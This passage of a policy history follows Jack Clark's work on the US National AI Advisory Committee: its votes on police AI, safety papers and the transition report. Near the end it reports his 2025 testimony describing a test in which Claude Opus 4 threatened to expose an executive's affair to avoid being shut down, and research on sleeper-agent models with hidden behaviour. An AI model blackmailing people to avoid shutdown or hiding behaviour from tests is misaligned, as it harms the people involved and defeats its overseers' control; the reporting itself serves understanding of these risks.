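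The full committee also turned the four earlier critics' September proposal on civil rights into a recommendation, NAIAC's *Implementing the NIST AI RMF with a Rights-Respecting Approach* (2023). The committee asked agencies to define what algorithmic discrimination means in their own areas and to develop the technical ability to enforce the law against it. The recommendation was narrower than the legislation the four had wanted in May.

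### Clark under his own name

Clark spoke publicly about AI at least twice that summer. On 22 June, NIST announced a video interview on generative AI with Clark and Navrina Singh, another committee member. Elham Tabassi, a NIST official who also supported the committee's work, interviewed them. NIST introduced Clark as a co-founder of Anthropic and Singh as the head of Credo AI. It mentioned the committee's new report further down the page but did not say that either was a member.

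On 18 July Clark briefed the UN Security Council by video at its first meeting on AI's threats to international peace. He again appeared as a co-founder of Anthropic. Lederer (2023) reports the speech for the Associated Press in *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted*, without mentioning the committee.

Clark told the council that the world could not rely on a handful of companies to guarantee the safety of systems that nobody yet understood. He warned that very few companies were developing AI, that it could behave unpredictably, and that people could misuse it. A system with knowledge of biology, for example, might help someone make a biological weapon.

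Clark argued for better testing of AI systems. He said there were no standards or even best practices for testing advanced systems for "discrimination, misuse or safety", which made it hard for governments to write policy and gave companies an information advantage. In his view, regulation should begin with the ability to evaluate a system for a particular capability or flaw, and would fail if it began with "grand policy ideas" that nobody could back up with measurements. He said reliable tests would let governments hold companies to account, and that without them companies might capture the regulators.

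This was the argument of his note in the first report, now applied to international security. It also fits several of the committee's later papers. In October the committee complained that companies kept their safety test results to themselves, and in December it wanted the government to lead research on evaluation. Clark had made both points in July, but the committee may not have got them from him. NIST had already been working on AI measurement, and members were also considering how to match regulation to specific harms in the July guide.

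Clark and the committee differed in emphasis. In December the committee wanted the government to measure AI's effects on people and society, especially on marginalised communities. Clark listed discrimination among the things to test for, but in Lederer's account he spent more time on weapons, unpredictable behaviour and the power of a few companies.

None of Clark's reported remarks concerned human extinction. He presented testing as useful against both present harms, such as discrimination, and future ones, such as AI-designed weapons. He could therefore have supported the October statement without changing his position, or thought it unnecessary because better tests would help with both kinds of harm.

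## Recorded votes, the end of the term and the fate of the advice, 2024 to 2025

The clearest record of Clark taking part in a committee decision is from 22 February 2024. According to NAIAC's *Meeting Minutes* (2024), he joined the meeting remotely and voted four times. All four votes were on work by the law enforcement subcommittee, of which he was not a member.

### Four votes on police use of AI

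The first item was a roadmap for the subcommittee's future work. It categorized the ways police use AI and, separately, the legal and ethical issues.

The next two concerned the inventories in which federal agencies list their uses of AI. Agencies could leave out "common commercial products", and the subcommittee wanted to stop law enforcement agencies from using this exception for tools that affect people's rights or safety. For example, if investigators used ordinary image search software to identify a suspect, the agency would have to list the software.

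Agencies could also leave out "sensitive law enforcement" uses, but had no standard criteria for deciding what was sensitive. Under the proposal, they could leave out a use only if disclosing it would seriously undermine investigations or endanger officers or the public. They would have to document each claim, get approval from the agency's chief AI officer and accept a further check. Reggie Townsend of SAS asked whether this might hinder police work. Subcommittee members replied that the inventories reveal very little about each tool.

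The last proposal would make federal law enforcement agencies publish a policy for every AI tool that affects rights or safety. David Danks, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, saw a conflict with the exception for sensitive uses. The members agreed that agencies should write a policy for every such tool but publish only those for tools that belong in the inventory.

| Item | Clark | Approve | Approve with edits | Recuse | Absent or no response |
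|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap | Approve with edits | 1 | 18 | 0 | 5 |
| Commercial products exception | Approve | 7 | 11 | 1 | 5 |
| Sensitive law enforcement exception | Approve with edits | 0 | 16 | 1 | 7 |
| Public use policies | Approve with edits | 0 | 15 | 0 | 8 |

(The last row adds up to 23 instead of 24 because Christina Montgomery of IBM is missing from that roll call.)

No member voted against any item. Ashley Llorens of Microsoft recused himself from the vote on commercial products, and Ayanna Howard recused herself from the vote on sensitive uses. The minutes give no reasons for the recusals. Clark and the members from Google and Amazon took part in the vote on commercial products.

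"Approve with edits" probably meant little more than accepting the changes the members had just discussed, since everyone who voted on the last two items chose it. Clark and six others approved the commercial products recommendation as drafted, which was his only distinctive choice. The recommendations fit his argument that AI policy needs better information, but members with quite different views also voted for them.

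Clark does not appear as a speaker in the minutes. Many of the comments come from unnamed "members", so he may have spoken.

Records of the committee's later meetings that year are less complete. NAIAC's *Listening Session Minutes* (2024) list six members as present on 10 July, when the committee heard from the public, and Clark is not one of them. According to NAIAC's *Agenda* (2024), the 22 July meeting was for debating drafts. Six months later, NAIAC's website still marked the summaries of the 22 July, 1 August and 4 September meetings as "coming soon".

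### What counts as AI safety

On 5 March 2024 the committee held two panels on AI safety with 15 outside experts. According to the agenda (NAIAC, 2024), the first panel was to cover what to test for and the second how to test for it. The speakers included academics, a former National Cyber Director, and staff from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. None came from Anthropic, although the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, sent its director.

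The panels led to NAIAC's *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) on AI safety, which the committee approved that spring. The committee defined safety broadly to include failures of the technology, such as a self-driving car that doesn't recognise people with darker skin as pedestrians. The definition also covers harm from a system that works as designed, such as a language model that writes a convincing scam email.

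The committee called this second kind of concern "sociotechnical" because it depends on the people and organisations around the technology. It compared AI with bridges and nuclear plants. The 1907 Quebec Bridge collapse and the Chernobyl disaster had organisational as well as technical causes, and an engineer who inspected only the steel or the reactor would have missed the organisational ones. The committee argued that, for the same reason, testing the model alone cannot establish that an AI system is safe.

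Its main recommendation was that the US AI Safety Institute develop rigorous standards for evaluating:

- near-term and long-term risks
- simple automated decision systems as well as the most advanced models
- technical weaknesses, inaccuracies and failures
- the effects of AI systems on society

The committee thought existing tests focused too heavily on what AI systems can do. It cited research by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, who found that 86% of evaluations of generative AI covered capabilities rather than how people interact with a system or how it affects society. To correct this, the committee suggested tests with human users, checks for discrimination, reviews of organisations' safety practices, staged releases, and impact studies before and after release.

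It also wanted the government to start using existing methods such as red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. These methods still needed work, since testers had no agreed best practices for red-teaming AI and no standard way to report results. The committee asked for substantial research funding through the institute, NIST, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, but didn't name a sum.

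The committee called the evidence for catastrophic risks "for now, largely speculative", but still counted preparation for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers as part of safety. It warned against focusing on any one kind of risk at the expense of the others. This was more balanced than its October 2023 statement, in which it had warned only about giving existential risk too much attention.

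Such a broad definition doesn't help anyone choose what to test. A small institute can't test everything from benefit systems to bioweapons, and the committee did not say what should come first.

Clark was not one of the paper's six contributors, who were the members of the working group on safety, trust and rights. A quorum of the committee approved the paper, but it does not show who voted or how they voted.

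### The paper with Clark's name on it

Clark is a named contributor to another paper from May 2024, NAIAC's *Recommendations* (2024) on using AI in science. The committee asked funding agencies to pay for AI training for scientists at every career stage. It also wanted an assessment of what each science needs beyond the shared computing and data of the National AI Research Resource, since a biologist and an astrophysicist may need different models and equipment.

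The paper also proposes quantitative measures of how much AI contributes to scientific progress, an idea that sounds like Clark's. The six contributors are the six members of the AI Futures working group, so the list is good evidence that he took part in the work but little evidence of which sentences he wrote.

The group had also planned work closer to Clark's interests. In its Year Two report, NAIAC named measuring AI's impact on society and the economy as one of the group's three priorities. In February 2024 the group expected to publish findings and recommendations on AI and the economy within six months. NIST's January 2025 list of committee papers includes neither these nor a separate paper on measurement.

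The committee's other papers that year were mostly about government. It recommended ways to check public services for racial and gender disparities without collecting too much private data. It also recommended more authority and resources for agencies to buy AI responsibly, and public summaries of how law enforcement agencies use high-risk AI. In September it added advice on field tests of police tools.

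NAIAC's *Final Meeting Agenda* (2024) for 2 May lists recommendations on minimum standards for disclosing the data behind AI models, with a findings paper beneath them. The committee eventually published only "proceedings" on this subject, a summary of what experts had told it. The same agenda includes a proposal for statewide collections of police body camera footage, which is not in NIST's list.

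### The last months of the term

In September 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced four new members: Aneesh Chopra, Angie Cooper, Christopher Howard and Beth Cobert, a former acting head of the government's personnel office. Their appointment brought the committee back to 27 members, and their terms would run until September 2027. The other 23 members, including the chair, the vice chair and Clark, were due to finish in April 2025.

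The committee began planning for the next president before the election. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) Hybrid Meeting, October 10, 2024* (2024), a notice for its meeting in San Diego, listed a discussion of a draft transition report. By 22 January 2025, two days after Donald Trump took office, the draft's title included his name.

The draft (NAIAC, 2025) covered ten areas: the workforce, AI literacy, education, science, health, government, small business, governance, AI for the American people and law enforcement. The committee tied its advice to executive orders from Trump's first term and suggested that he again appoint a chief technology officer. It also wrongly wrote that he had signed the committee's founding law on 20 December 2019. Congress passed that law over his veto on 1 January 2021.

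The committee continued to argue for AI safety under the new administration, on commercial grounds. It warned that without safety benchmarks, investors and users would not trust AI and the market would struggle. It wanted a significant increase in the AI Safety Institute's budget, which was then about $10 million, and pointed out that venture capitalists had invested about $290 billion in AI over five years. It also proposed a shared system for evaluating the AI models that agencies use, based on the government's existing programme for approving cloud services.

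The members met online on 28 January. NAIAC's *Draft Agenda* (2025) allowed one hour for the meeting. FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* (2025) reports that they voted in favour of the draft but does not give individual votes.

In March the committee voted on a final version. A person familiar with the report said it would go to NIST and the Commerce Secretary, and then to the White House, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations* (2025). The area called "AI governance" in January had become "AI standards and governance".

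Clark's term probably ended as scheduled in April 2025. The membership list that gives this date was already online in January, so it shows only when his term was expected to end. It gives early end dates for two members who had left, Sayan Chakraborty and Frank Pasquale, so Clark had apparently not resigned by January. There is no sign that he left in the final three months or that the Secretary gave him a second term.

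### A committee without meetings

The committee formally outlived his term. The U.S. Code provision that created it requires the Commerce Secretary to have such a committee, which gave it some protection when the department began closing others. The department ended 14 discretionary committees in February 2025, and four more closed that September. The department's *Federal Advisory Committees* page still lists the National AI Advisory Committee without the "terminated" label.

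NIST was looking for new members in late summer 2025, as the law firm Akin (2025) noted in a newsletter. By July 2026, however, there were no meetings on the calendar, and NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page no longer listed members. Readers had to request the list by email.

### Did the White House take the advice?

The committee's best claim to influence concerned President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, which came out five months after its first report. In NAIAC's *Statement* (2023), issued that November, the committee wrote that the order "adopts major recommendations" from the report. In its Year Two report, it wrote that the order and other recent actions had "fulfilled and operationalized many priorities" from the first report, and it paired its proposals with corresponding White House actions. These are eight of the nine pairs:

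| First-year proposal | Executive order | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A senior AI official at each agency | A chief AI officer at each agency | Close |
| At least three agencies try NIST's risk framework | A range of agencies adopt it | Close |
| An Emerging Technology Council | A White House council for AI only | Partial |
| A National AI Research Resource | A pilot version | Partial |
| Lower immigration barriers for technical talent | A review of immigration routes for experts | Partial |
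| A Digital Service Academy | Faster hiring of people with AI skills | Weak |
| A research institute with allies | An international framework for AI risks | Weak |
| An international coalition on AI and climate | Energy Department partnerships on AI models | Weak |

The ninth pair matched the order's language on civil rights and workers with the note by the four members who had criticised the first report. The committee therefore counted the note among its successes, although it had declined to base its own advice on it.

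Even a close match doesn't prove that the White House got an idea from the committee. The order describes the research resource pilot as consistent with the recommendations of the task force that had planned it, and does not mention the committee there. Many of the other ideas were also circulating by 2023.

The committee sometimes overstated what had come of its advice. NAIAC's *Impact*, a one-page summary, credited the order with "implementing" the research resource, though the order had only launched a pilot. The Year Two report said the committee's December 2023 advice on the AI Safety Institute had "now been implemented by the White House". But the institute had opened a month before the committee gave that advice, which mainly asked for enough money for the institute to do its own research. The committee was still asking for that money in January 2025.

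The January draft helps check the other claims, because the committee had no reason to repeat requests the government had already met. The committee again asked for a fully staffed National AI Initiative Office, the research institute with allies, a task force to help small businesses adopt AI, and a national AI literacy campaign. It also proposed AI incident response teams again, this time as an international network.

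The observatory, the proposal closest to Clark's note on measurement, appears in neither the nine pairs nor the January draft. The committee did ask for a review of AI spending across the agencies that fund science, which would have been part of the observatory's work.

### After the executive order

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, but some policies that matched the committee's advice survived. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to keep their chief AI officers or appoint new ones. The research resource pilot continued, and in July the administration's *America's AI Action Plan* called for a permanent way to run it. The plan also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the risk framework that the committee had heavily promoted.

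In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center would keep making voluntary agreements with AI companies and lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, including those of Chinese systems. These duties cover only part of what the committee had wanted in May 2024, when it asked for equal attention to discrimination and other effects on society.

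### Clark's testimony in June 2025

On 25 June 2025 Clark testified before the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. He spoke as Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy and did not mention his time on the advisory committee. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he asked Congress to strengthen export controls on advanced chips, get agencies to use more AI, and invest in the government's ability to test AI models through CAISI.

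He wanted the centre to test for two kinds of risk. The first was misuse, such as help with biological weapons. In Anthropic's tests, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had refused to answer only four of 24 expert-level questions about such weapons, while two of Anthropic's own models had refused 12 and 13. Anthropic was comparing itself with a competitor, which is a good argument for having the government run such tests.

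The second risk was that AI systems might do things their developers never intended. Anthropic had set up its model Claude Opus 4 as an assistant at a fictional company and given it emails showing that it would soon be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair to avoid being shut down. Clark said that models from every major AI lab behaved similarly in tests, but that nobody had yet seen this in the real world.

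The experiment was artificial, but it gave Congress more concrete evidence than the "largely speculative" kind the committee had described a year earlier. Clark also acknowledged that testing has limits. Anthropic's research on "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, suggested that some risks are hard to find with tests, so the public also has to be able to trust the developer.

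He asked for government evaluations that stay private, since developers can train their models to do well on public ones. He did not propose a budget or ask Congress to require testing. Anthropic already had a voluntary agreement with NIST that let the government test its models before release but left the decision to release them to the company alone.

Anthropic signed that agreement in August 2024, while Clark was on a committee that NIST administered. Five months later, the committee asked for more money for the NIST institute that did this testing. Clark may have recused himself from the vote on this request under the conflict-of-interest rules, but the published accounts of the meeting don't establish whether he did.

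By late 2026, federal testing was still officially voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July.
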